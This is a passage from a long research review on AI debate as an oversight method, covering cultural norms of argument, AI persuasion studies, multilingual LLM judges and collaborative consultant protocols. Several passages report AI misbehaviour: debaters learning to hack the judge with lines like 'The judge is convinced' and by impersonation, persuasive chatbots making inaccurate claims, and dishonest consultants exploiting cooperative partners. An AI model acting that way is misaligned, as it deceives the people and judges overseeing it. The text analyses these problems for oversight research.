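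To explain the results, Karaslaan and colleagues used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. In their model, a reader estimates r, the probability that the source is reliable. An unreliable source is as likely to argue for a false conclusion as for a true one, so its argument gives the reader no reason to change their belief. Suppose a reliable source would support the conclusion 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, and the reader initially thinks the conclusion is 50% likely. By Bayes' theorem, the reader's new probability is 0.5 + 0.4r.

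When the source was highly reliable, the model's estimates of r were 0.93 for the Turkish participants and 0.90 for the English speakers. With the numbers above, both groups would end up 86% or 87% sure. For the least reliable sources, the estimates were 0.24 for the Turkish participants and 0.40 for the English speakers, which would leave them about 60% and 66% sure.

On this account, both groups follow the same rule and differ only in the numbers they put into it. Karaslaan and colleagues distinguish such norms from procedural ones, like the rules of a court, which rest on convention and can be expected to vary. The Nyāya rule that a debater loses after failing to restate a point would be procedural, as would most of the historical manuals' rules about who must speak when.

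The model was fairly good at predicting the answers of people whose data were not used to fit it, accounting for 93% of the variation in the Turkish averages and 80% in the English ones. But it has eleven adjustable numbers for each person's 36 ratings, so it could fit many patterns. The result shows that one rule can describe both groups' answers, though not that both groups use it. The samples also differed in other ways, since the English speakers were about 14 years older on average and answered online for pay, while the Turkish students answered in class.

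### Personal attacks and disguised threats

People in different countries agree more about which moves are unfair. The main evidence comes from pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that defines a fallacy as breaking a rule for resolving a disagreement. Under its "freedom rule", for example, people may not stop each other from stating or doubting a view. *Ad hominem* attacks break this rule because they try to disqualify the speaker instead of answering the point.

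*The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) reports the first study in a 13-year project that covered 24 fallacies. The study tested whether people with no training in argumentation theory see ad hominem attacks as unreasonable, and whether they see some as more unreasonable than others. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2014) conclude from the project that ordinary people consider fallacious moves unreasonable and sound moves reasonable.

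The team repeated the *ad hominem* test in several countries. Participants read short dialogues and rated the last speaker's move. The move was either sound or one of three kinds of attack. A direct attack calls the opponent stupid or dishonest, an indirect attack casts suspicion on their motives, and a "you too" reply accuses them of hypocrisy. The table gives effect sizes, which measure how differently participants rated each kind of attack and the sound moves, with zero meaning no difference.

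| Sample | Direct attack | Indirect attack | "You too" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, original | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Netherlands, repeated | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| England | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Germany | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Spain, original | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Spain, repeated | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Indonesia | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The order is the same in all seven samples, with direct attacks standing out most and "you too" replies least. Every comparison was statistically significant except "you too" in the original Spanish study. The sizes of the differences vary. Spain was level with Germany and Indonesia when the researchers repeated the study, though the original alone might have suggested that Spaniards are unusually tolerant of insults.

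It isn't surprising that people are more lenient towards "you too" arguments, since the accusation is sometimes fair. The later Mohists had a rule against rejecting a kind of reason that one also uses.

Garssen, in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks*, limits the project's main conclusion to clear cases, which a debater who wants to win would avoid. For example, Dutch participants found *ad baculum* arguments, which use a threat to silence someone, more reasonable when they could also read the threat as advice. *For your own good* (2026) reports the same result in China, so a trained debater could exploit the same weakness in judges from both countries.

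### Group discussion and correct answers

Mercier argues that people might share these standards because humans evolved the ability to reason in order to argue, both to find reasons that convince others and to check the reasons others offer. If so, people everywhere should have these basic skills, whatever their culture's norms about open disagreement.

His theory also predicts that discussion will help groups solve problems, because a person who has found the answer can show the others why it is right. Researchers tested this in Japan and in a Maya community, and discussion improved people's answers in both places.

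These tasks had right answers that the experimenters could check, whereas the experiments on evidence and fallacies didn't score anyone for accuracy. Some of Hornikx's claims, like the one about waiters, could be tested, but he measured only how much the evidence changed people's ratings. Karaslaan and colleagues used questions such as whether capital punishment works and whether globalisation is dangerous, and had no answer key for them.

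The Japanese and Maya results are good evidence that arguing can help people find the truth in societies with different attitudes to argument. They are less informative about AI debate on questions whose answers nobody can check. A group solving a logic problem can recognise a correct demonstration, and its members all want the right answer. In AI debate, one speaker may be trying to keep the judge from the right answer.

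### AI persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems are now better than people at changing minds in writing. It describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to an AI system or a person.

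The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had at least reached the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2.

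The study was largely British, and its experiments weren't designed to compare countries. It used British policies, the members of the public who acted as persuaders were a representative UK sample, and the canvassers worked for a UK firm. The people they tried to persuade were adults from an online panel who spoke fluent English.

The AI systems' advantage came mainly from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against AI and seen what it would have written in their place. A word limit like the one Khan and colleagues used can therefore limit how persuasive an AI debater is, as well as how much the judge has to read.

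Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people in which the settings that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate.

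In these conversations only one side had prepared a case, whereas a debate judge also hears an opponent. But if judges can't detect falsehoods themselves, they depend heavily on that opponent to find them and explain them well. Immediate effects also matter more in a debate than in politics, because a debate judge gives a verdict straight away. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

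Lin, Rand and colleagues compared countries in experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot argued for one of the leading candidates, and according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew it would try to persuade them. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports the effects on people who had favoured the other side, measured on a 100-point scale.

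| Country | Participants | Effect on opposing voters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 points towards Trump |
| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The table can't show whether Canadians and Poles are more open to argument than Americans, because the countries differed in their candidates, parties and campaigns as well as in culture. Americans may already have made up their minds about Trump and Harris. Vargiu and Nai report that the same researchers got effects of ten points or more in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the reason for the larger effects in Canada and Poland is hard to pinpoint.

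The results also measure attitudes, and there is no standard for a correct vote, so a ten-point shift could mean that a chatbot informed people or misled them. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though they were told to stick to facts. Some patterns held across countries, such as facts and evidence persuading people more than talk about a candidate's personality.

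### Order and weight

In these experiments, people in different countries differed mostly in how much weight they gave to evidence, and only occasionally in which evidence they put first. The clearest difference in order is that Dutch readers ranked experts below statistics, while French readers ranked them equally. No study found a country where people trusted a passer-by over a professor, or thought an insult fairer than a sound reply.

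The differences in weight are small to moderate. Dutch and French students' sensitivity to the quality of evidence differed by about 0.28 standard deviations for experts and 0.23 for statistics, as calculated from the published test results, so the two groups' scores would overlap by about 90%. Turkish and English-speaking participants differed by about 0.15 standard deviations over the most reliable sources and 0.64 over the least reliable. The larger difference would leave an overlap of about 75% and is close to the gap between Chinese and American students in Peng and Nisbett's study of persuasive arguments.

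A difference in weight can still reverse a verdict. Suppose that in the vacation debate Bob quotes a passport official who says two weeks is enough, while Alice quotes three unconnected travellers who each say it isn't. Assume that the judge starts undecided, gives the official the reliability that Karaslaan and colleagues estimated for their best sources, and gives each traveller the reliability they estimated for their worst. As before, reliable sources are right 90% of the time.

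For a judge with average English-speaking values, each traveller multiplies the odds in Alice's favour by about 1.9, so the three together multiply them by 7.2. The official multiplies the odds in Bob's favour by 6.0, so Alice wins narrowly. For a judge with average Turkish values, the three travellers together multiply Alice's odds by only 3.2 and the official multiplies Bob's by 6.7, so Bob wins comfortably. Both judges trust the official more than any one traveller and combine the evidence by the same rule. Nobody has tested this prediction on real debates, and many individual judges in either group would decide the other way.

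## Language models as judges when the language changes

Training a debater takes more verdicts than people can easily supply, so developers often use a language model as the judge. The judge's standards come from its training data, which mixes text from many countries, and from the instructions experimenters write. If those standards change with the language of the debate, a debater trained on verdicts in Chinese could learn to argue differently from one trained on verdicts in English.

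Language, culture and norms of argument are easy to confuse. Norms of argument are only one part of a culture, which also includes things like etiquette and family customs. These norms can vary among speakers of one language and can also be shared across languages.

Instructions can change the norm while the language stays the same. Prasad and Nguyen tell their judge in plain English to ignore presentation, put each argument in its strongest form and add no arguments of its own. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) has its judge consider persuasiveness and conciseness, along with factuality, rebuttal and consistency. A fluent debater with thin evidence would probably do better under the second set of instructions.

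### The same answers in English and Chinese

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested whether LLM judges keep their verdicts when only the language changes. The test uses 419 items, each with an instruction, two responses and a label recording which response follows the instruction better. A language model translated every item into Chinese and into the mixture of Chinese and English common in technical writing. The model was instructed to preserve every mistake, because a translation that repaired the worse response would make the label wrong.

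Four judges each compared every pair of responses in all three versions and in both orders, giving six verdicts per item. Each judge also compared the better response in English with its Chinese translation, again in both orders, and should have called a tie. Each judge therefore gave eight verdicts on each of 419 items, for a total of 13,408 across the four judges.

| Judge | Accuracy in English | In Chinese | In mixed text | Verdicts that changed, English to Chinese | English to mixed |
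|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

Every judge was most accurate in English, but changing the language also corrected some wrong verdicts. GPT-4.1 Mini's results imply that about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and about 4% went from wrong to right. The accuracy figures give half credit for a tie.

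The four judges called between 82% and 98% of the translated pairs a tie. When they did pick a winner, all four picked the Chinese version more often, so they had no general preference for English text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the strongest preference for Chinese, choosing it in 15.0% of all the translated pairs and English in 2.6%.

Some of the changed verdicts may have nothing to do with language. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, averaged over the four judges, so order matters about as much as language. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning four judges on the same material changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts. Yin gives no comparable figure. Random variation wouldn't make all four of Yin's judges less accurate in Chinese, but poor translations could. Software flagged 19 suspicious items, and leaving them out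 lowered the range of changed verdicts only slightly, to 9.1–13.8%. Yin acknowledges that this doesn't replace a check by bilingual people.

The items also test instruction following rather than debate, so nobody rebuts anyone or bears a burden of proof. Since the better response is supposed to be the same in every language, a judge that changes its verdict must have been wrong at least once. That error doesn't show that the judge applies one norm in English and another in Chinese. After inspecting some of the disagreements, Yin suggests that judges sometimes reward a fluent translation and check less strictly whether it follows the instruction.

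### Agreement across 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, covered more languages with a simpler task. They gave five models the same questions with correct answers in several languages, and asked them either to say whether each answer was correct or to grade it from 1 to 5. The five sets of questions covered 25 languages in total, but no set was available in all of them. The instructions were always in English. They measured how well each model's verdicts agreed across languages with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate judge. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, and the average was about 0.3. Verdicts on Spanish and German answers tended to match the English verdicts better than did verdicts on answers in languages with less training data, such as Telugu.

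An average kappa of 0.3 understates how consistent the verdicts were, because every answer being judged was correct. A judge that nearly always says "correct" will nearly always agree with itself, but its kappa can still be low, because random verdicts in the same proportions would agree almost as often. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) warns about this effect in its own, similar data.

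Fu and Liu's figures show how much kappa can differ from the rate at which verdicts match. On questions about a short passage, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. Calculating from those two numbers, its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on a summarising task where its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time. Some of the inconsistency is real, however. Llama 3.3 accepted 54% of correct translations, and its verdicts matched about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random verdicts in the same proportions.

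Using only correct answers also makes a judge that accepts everything look perfect. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) therefore measures accuracy as well as consistency, and points out that a judge can be consistently wrong. Taking a vote across languages can even reduce accuracy. On two of the paper's six tests, the vote was right 49.0% and 50.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% and 67.0% for the ordinary judge.

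### The language of the instructions

Yin, and separately Fu and Liu, translated what the judge reads. Mehrabi and colleagues translated the rules it applies, which is closer to the question of norms. As part of a study of nine ways of instructing a judge, with four models and 27 languages, they kept the answers the same and translated the instructions and scoring criteria from English into the language of the answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score given by Gemma 3 rose by 0.83, while the average given by Aya Expanse fell by 0.32. Aya's scores for Yoruba fell by 2.16.

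If writing the criteria in Yoruba or Persian led the judges to apply the norms of Yoruba or Persian speakers, their scores would probably have moved in roughly the same direction. They moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the change has more to do with how each model handles the language. Gemma's unusually low scores under the basic English instructions may also have contributed, since part of its rise brought it back into line with the other judges. Translation quality may have played a part too, because native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages.

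Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, looked more closely at how judges read rules. They wrote 12 criteria for a counsellor's behaviour in a support conversation, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. They worded each criterion in four ways, in both Korean and English: as a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a conditional, and a rule with an exception. Six low-cost models from three companies applied these versions to the same conversations.

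Models from different companies agreed less when the rules were in Korean (a kappa of 0.687, compared with 0.745 in English). Translating a rule changed about 11% of verdicts for plain requirements and 15–16% for the other kinds of rule. But rewording a rule within one language, without changing its meaning, changed about as many verdicts (11–15%).

In one case, the Korean rule, in its negated form, was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The counsellor summarised the conversation in the last turn. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly noted this but ruled that it broke the rule. Rules of debate often have this double-negative form. Taşköprüzade's questioner, for instance, may not reject a whole proof without giving a reason, and a judge that misread the rule in the same way would penalise questioners for giving one.

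Han and Kim measured consistency, not accuracy, and a language model wrote all their materials. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model they ran for reference, reversed itself between plain and negated Korean rules in only 3.5% of the constructed cases, so better judges may largely avoid the problem. Few researchers check for it. In a large archive of language research, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 that use them as evaluators across several languages or in languages with little data.

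### One language, two countries

In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government institutes compared an LLM judge with human annotators in ten languages on whether a model's responses to risky requests were acceptable. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the judge had accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Each language had its own small group of annotators, so the figures may partly reflect differences between those groups.

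In the Cantonese part of the exercise, the requests were in the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but the Canadian team assessed the responses from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in Canada in 2016, so a request designed to test whether a model would help to infringe it was no longer a valid test there. The same Cantonese request could therefore be harmful in one country and not in another. The Canadian team also complained that the LLM judge did not account for regional context.

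### Debates in six languages

*Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026) examines what debaters did over whole debates, but not who won. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) debated 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. Each debate had eight turns, and for each motion the same models took the same roles in every language.

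Lai wanted to know whether later turns bring in new arguments or return to old ones. A language model first splits each turn into between one and four claims. Another program turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for claims with similar meanings. The score for a claim *a* is

r(a) = max z(a)·z(b), taken over every earlier claim *b* in the same debate,

where z(a) is the embedding of *a*, scaled to length one. The score is 1 if the embedding of some earlier claim points in exactly the same direction, and it falls as the closest earlier claim gets less similar. Averaging over the claims in a turn gives the score for that turn.

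Chinese debates scored about 0.05 higher than English ones with each of the three embedding programs Lai used, and the gap appeared with all four models. The other four languages scored below English with one program and above it with the other two.

The score is a poor guide to repetition in any single pair of claims. When bilingual annotators labelled 200 pairs by how much the later claim repeated the earlier one, they mostly agreed with each other, but their labels had a correlation of only 0.195 with the score. This is partly because a good rebuttal is about the same thing as the claim it answers. If Alice says that the passport won't arrive in time and Bob replies that it will arrive in two weeks, the score may be high even though Bob has repeated nothing. The score is more informative across many debates, because the pairs with the highest scores include more real repetition.

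Much of the gap also seems to come from the wording or from how the embedding programs represent Chinese. When Lai translated the Chinese debates on 30 of the motions into English and scored them again, the gap fell from 0.047 to 0.009. A small difference remained after Lai allowed for the effects of translation.

None of this can reveal a cultural norm. The debaters were all language models, and Lai states that the result is not evidence of how Chinese or English speakers argue. A norm is also a standard rather than a frequency. Nyāya counts repetition as a condition of defeat unless the restatement serves a purpose. A judge applying that rule would have to decide why a debater had returned to a point, and the score can't distinguish the reasons.

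Lai also tried an explicit rule, telling each debater to add at least one new argument, example or consideration. Scores fell in all six languages, but the gap between Chinese and English hardly changed. Another model rated the debates for quality, and its ratings of engagement and final arguments improved significantly only in English. The same stated norm can therefore have different effects in different languages, even with the same models debating.

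### Debates about culture

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tests debate on short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Two models read a story and decide whether a character has behaved properly by the etiquette of a given country. They exchange comments and may revise their answers, and a larger model judges only if they still disagree. In 20 of 21 pairings of models, the final answer after debate was more accurate than the models' unaided answers.

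Culture is the subject of the debate here, but it doesn't set the rules. The question given to the models includes the relevant point of etiquette, which determines whether the character behaved well but not whether a debater argued well. The procedure is the same whichever country the story is about. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), the debaters play people from different cultures, such as a town planner in Amsterdam and a student from Guangzhou, but they too follow a single set of instructions.

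### Changing only the standard

To isolate the effect of norms, an experimenter could keep the debates in English and change only the judging rule. An LLM judge could read the same transcripts under two rules, one that treats an unanswered argument as conceded and one that counts an argument only if the debater has supported it. In half of the transcripts, one debater would make a decisive but unsupported claim that the other ignores, so that the two rules lead to different winners. In the other half, both debaters would support all their own arguments and answer all their opponent's, so the rule shouldn't affect the result.

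Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. Agreement with human labels isn't enough to show that a judge is valid. They found that simple models using only surface features could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public collections.

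The experimenter should state each rule explicitly rather than ask the judge to decide "as a Japanese reader would". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models don't reliably adopt specific cultural perspectives, even with optimised prompts. A persona also changes many things at once, and it isn't interchangeable with a language, as *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found for personal advice. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of models that judge images, separates the effects of persona and language by writing its American persona in both English and Chinese. Giving the judge a prior belief about the question would change its opinion but not the standard it uses to judge arguments.

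The test also needs a baseline for rewording. If rewording a rule changes 12% of verdicts and replacing it with a different rule changes 13%, the norm has had little visible effect. If replacing it changes 30%, most of that is probably due to the norm. The experimenter should compare individual verdicts, not just total wins, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. *Behind Aggregate Scores* kept the responses fixed, varied the judge's set-up and found that the overall score could stay almost the same while many individual judgements changed.

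A null result would be hard to interpret unless the experimenter knew that the judge had applied the rule. Han and Kim describe an experiment in which Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of scoring criteria and judges often kept their verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges too rarely give verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow it. Many of those judges listed evidence on both sides and then ruled for one. This would be a particular problem for norms like Dharmakīrti's, under which some debates have no winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges change their criteria between answers to the same question, and that having them write down the criteria once, in advance, substantially reduces the problem.

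Even a clean result would show only that verdicts depend on the norm. To find out whose norm it is, researchers would have to ask people in different places to judge the same debates.

No published study appears to have run this test on debates. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has a judge that would suit it. The judge's settings include a system of logic, a system of ethics, a weight for each and a threshold for deciding, and the judge can leave a dispute unresolved. An experimenter could change one setting while keeping the debate the same.

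Developers could also train a judge to apply a particular standard of argument. *Pramana* (2026) trained a model to reason in six steps adapted from Navya-Nyāya, a later form of Nyāya logic, which requires a concrete example to support an abstract claim. That model answers questions and doesn't judge debates, but a judge with the same training might rule against a debater who claimed that wherever there is smoke there is fire without giving an example, such as a kitchen.

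## Two changes to the protocol: joint inquiry and panels of judges

A judge with a fixed standard of argument still has to choose between two debaters who are both trying to win. Two proposals change that arrangement. One lets the AI systems look for the answer together, as in vāda, an Indian form of debate that aims to find the truth. The other keeps the contest but gives the verdict to several judges.

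### Looking for the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace the debaters with two "consultants", AI systems that may change their minds. They draw on human mediation, in which a third party helps two sides to agree instead of ruling between them. Their method, disagreement resolution, has five steps:

1. *Answering.* Each consultant answers a multiple-choice question alone and gives its reasons. The procedure continues only if the answers differ.
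2. *Finding the crux.* Each consultant reads the other's reasons and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. The crux is the disputed premise, step or sub-question behind the disagreement.
3. *Updating.* For each conflict, the consultant records whether its own argument is stronger, the other's is, or neither convinces. It also reports low, medium or high confidence in its answer.
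4. *Keeping or adopting.* It keeps its answer or takes over the other's, and writes out its reasoning afresh.
5. *Stopping.* The exchange ends when both give the same answer, or after five rounds.

A judge then confirms or overrides the shared answer. If the consultants still disagree, the judge decides whose reasoning is stronger.

One of their examples is a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and pick the correct intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 picks 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o picks 6, from 3 + 3. In the debate version, GPT-4o has to defend 6 for five rounds. It proposes 3 × 7 + 3, which does make 24 but leaves out one of the sevens. Claude points this out, and GPT-4o repeats the proposal. The judge isn't fooled, but the rules give GPT-4o no way to admit a mistake. In a joint inquiry, the missing seven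 would be the crux, and GPT-4o could drop its answer once it noticed the omission.

### What the accuracy figures show

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 questions where the two consultants had disagreed and one had been right. The questions came from the benchmarks GPQA (graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers used two pairs of consultants and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of benchmark, consultant pair and judge.

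| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never respond to each other | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges scored much higher with disagreement resolution (62.1%) than with debate (49.2%), but their debate score was no better than chance. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin would have scored about 50%. A judge who always followed the stronger consultant would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than disagreement resolution.

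That shortcut works only if someone knows which consultant is stronger. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a sample in which each consultant started out right about half the time. Their twelve results average 58.8% for disagreement resolution and 42.4% for debate, so joint inquiry did help, but it beat a coin toss by only about nine points.

In one case, discussion between the consultants also made judges less accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges were correct about 57% of the time when they saw separate arguments from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and about 38% of the time when the two models discussed the questions first.

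The advantage also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can follow a complicated dispute and learn from the conflict, while a weak one finds it easier to check an agreed answer.

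*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports better results for debate before weak judges. It concerns reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. In one version Alice argues alone, in another Bob replies, and in a third Alice then rebuts his reply. Her rebuttal helped more when the judge was weak. Training with a weakened judge and the rebuttal gave nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Jiang and colleagues didn't train their debaters, which may be one reason their weak judges got so little from debate.

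### When the consultants agree

In the main experiment with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants reached agreement on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their answer on 605 of them. The judge's accuracy is therefore roughly

P(both consultants end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. Because the consultants nearly always agree, the second term hardly matters.

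Jiang and colleagues see this as a strength, because the result no longer depends on a weak judge. But it leaves the consultants to decide what a good argument is. They have to say which of them has the stronger argument, but their instructions don't define "stronger", so they use whatever standard they learned in training. The judge is told to prefer derivations from first principles to unsupported assertions, but rarely needs to apply that standard. Two models that learned from similar text may agree because they share a norm of argument, and a judge who shares that norm will see nothing wrong.

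Agreement was also a poor guide to the truth. On about a third of the questions, both consultants settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. They attribute the good outcomes to calibration, which they measure by converting "high" confidence to a probability of 0.75 and taking the squared error. A consultant that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence nearly all the time, and a judge could learn little from those reports.

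They also prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants are well calibrated. The proof guarantees an accuracy of about 1 − 8β, where β is the larger of the two consultants' average squared errors. This guarantee exceeds 50% only if β is below 0.0625. With only three confidence levels, even a consultant that was always right and always highly confident would have an average squared error of exactly 0.0625. The published figures imply values of about 0.24 to 0.27, for which the formula guarantees nothing, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

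### Consultants that don't cooperate

The main objection is that the models may be dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants "generally adhere to the instructions and produce reliable reasoning", and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both protocols similarly. But researchers proposed debate largely because they could not assume honesty. Debate training rewards Bob for exposing Alice's lie even if he cares nothing for the truth, whereas in a joint inquiry he gains nothing by holding out against her. Debate's incentive may fail in practice, as it does when the flaw is too hard to find, but disagreement resolution has no incentive to replace it.

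When the consultants had to choose between keeping their own answer and adopting the other consultant's, GPT-4o switched 86% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 switched 46% of the time. A dishonest consultant that never switched would probably win against such a partner, whether or not it was right.

Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told one consultant to seek agreement by pleasing the other, or had it send the most persuasive of several drafts. Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7% and 71.4%. Neither change required a consultant to defend an answer it believed to be false. The experiments also don't show what would happen if developers used the protocol for training. If the reward depended on reaching agreement, models could learn to agree quickly instead of correctly.

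People who inquire together usually have other reasons to be honest, such as a reputation to protect. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. The Nyāyasūtra's advice to hold vāda with people who wish the inquirer well relies on a similar condition. Developers who can't be sure their AI systems meet this condition could use joint inquiry only to locate the crux, and then hold an ordinary debate about it.

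*Pramana*, the project that trained a model to reason in six steps from Nyāya logic, proposes using two Indian kinds of debate, vāda and jalpa, as protocols for AI agents. In the vāda protocol, several agents would specialise in different steps, exchange their intermediate reasoning and correct each other. In the jalpa protocol, agents would challenge each other's conclusions. If they still disagreed, the system could report that the evidence was insufficient. Both protocols are untested plans for future work. The proposed jalpa leaves out the quibbles and conditions of defeat that distinguished the original, so it resembles existing AI debate.

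Getting models to follow such rules could be difficult. On ten logic problems, *Pramana*'s larger model got every answer right but gave a complete and valid six-step argument for only four. In two of the other six, it left out the step of checking its reasoning for fallacies.

### Several judges for one debate

A panel is meant to make the judge harder to fool without changing the debaters' incentives. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* shows why developers might want that. When Alice argued alone, she learned to write lines such as "The judge is convinced" and to impersonate others. This kind of judge hacking works only as long as the judge keeps making the same mistake.

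AISI's cognitive science agenda, which Irving posted in August 2025, treats systematic human error as a problem to be solved by designing better procedures. Besides pooling, discussion and weighting by confidence, it suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The agenda assumes that someone could in theory know how good each AI output is, so it doesn't cover questions whose answer depends on the judge's norms.

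*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment on several of these ideas. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words. At the start, about half of the 507 participants held the right general belief about their topic and half held the wrong one.

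| Procedure for human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate with a single judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debate were statistically significant. The voting results come from regrouping the answers of people in the single-judge and discussion conditions. Individually, these people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Simple voting added about one point to that accuracy and weighted voting about four, so most of the improvement came from the debate.

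Discussion didn't make participants more accurate. Some participants read the debate and then talked it over for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion between one person and two language models didn't produce a significant improvement either.

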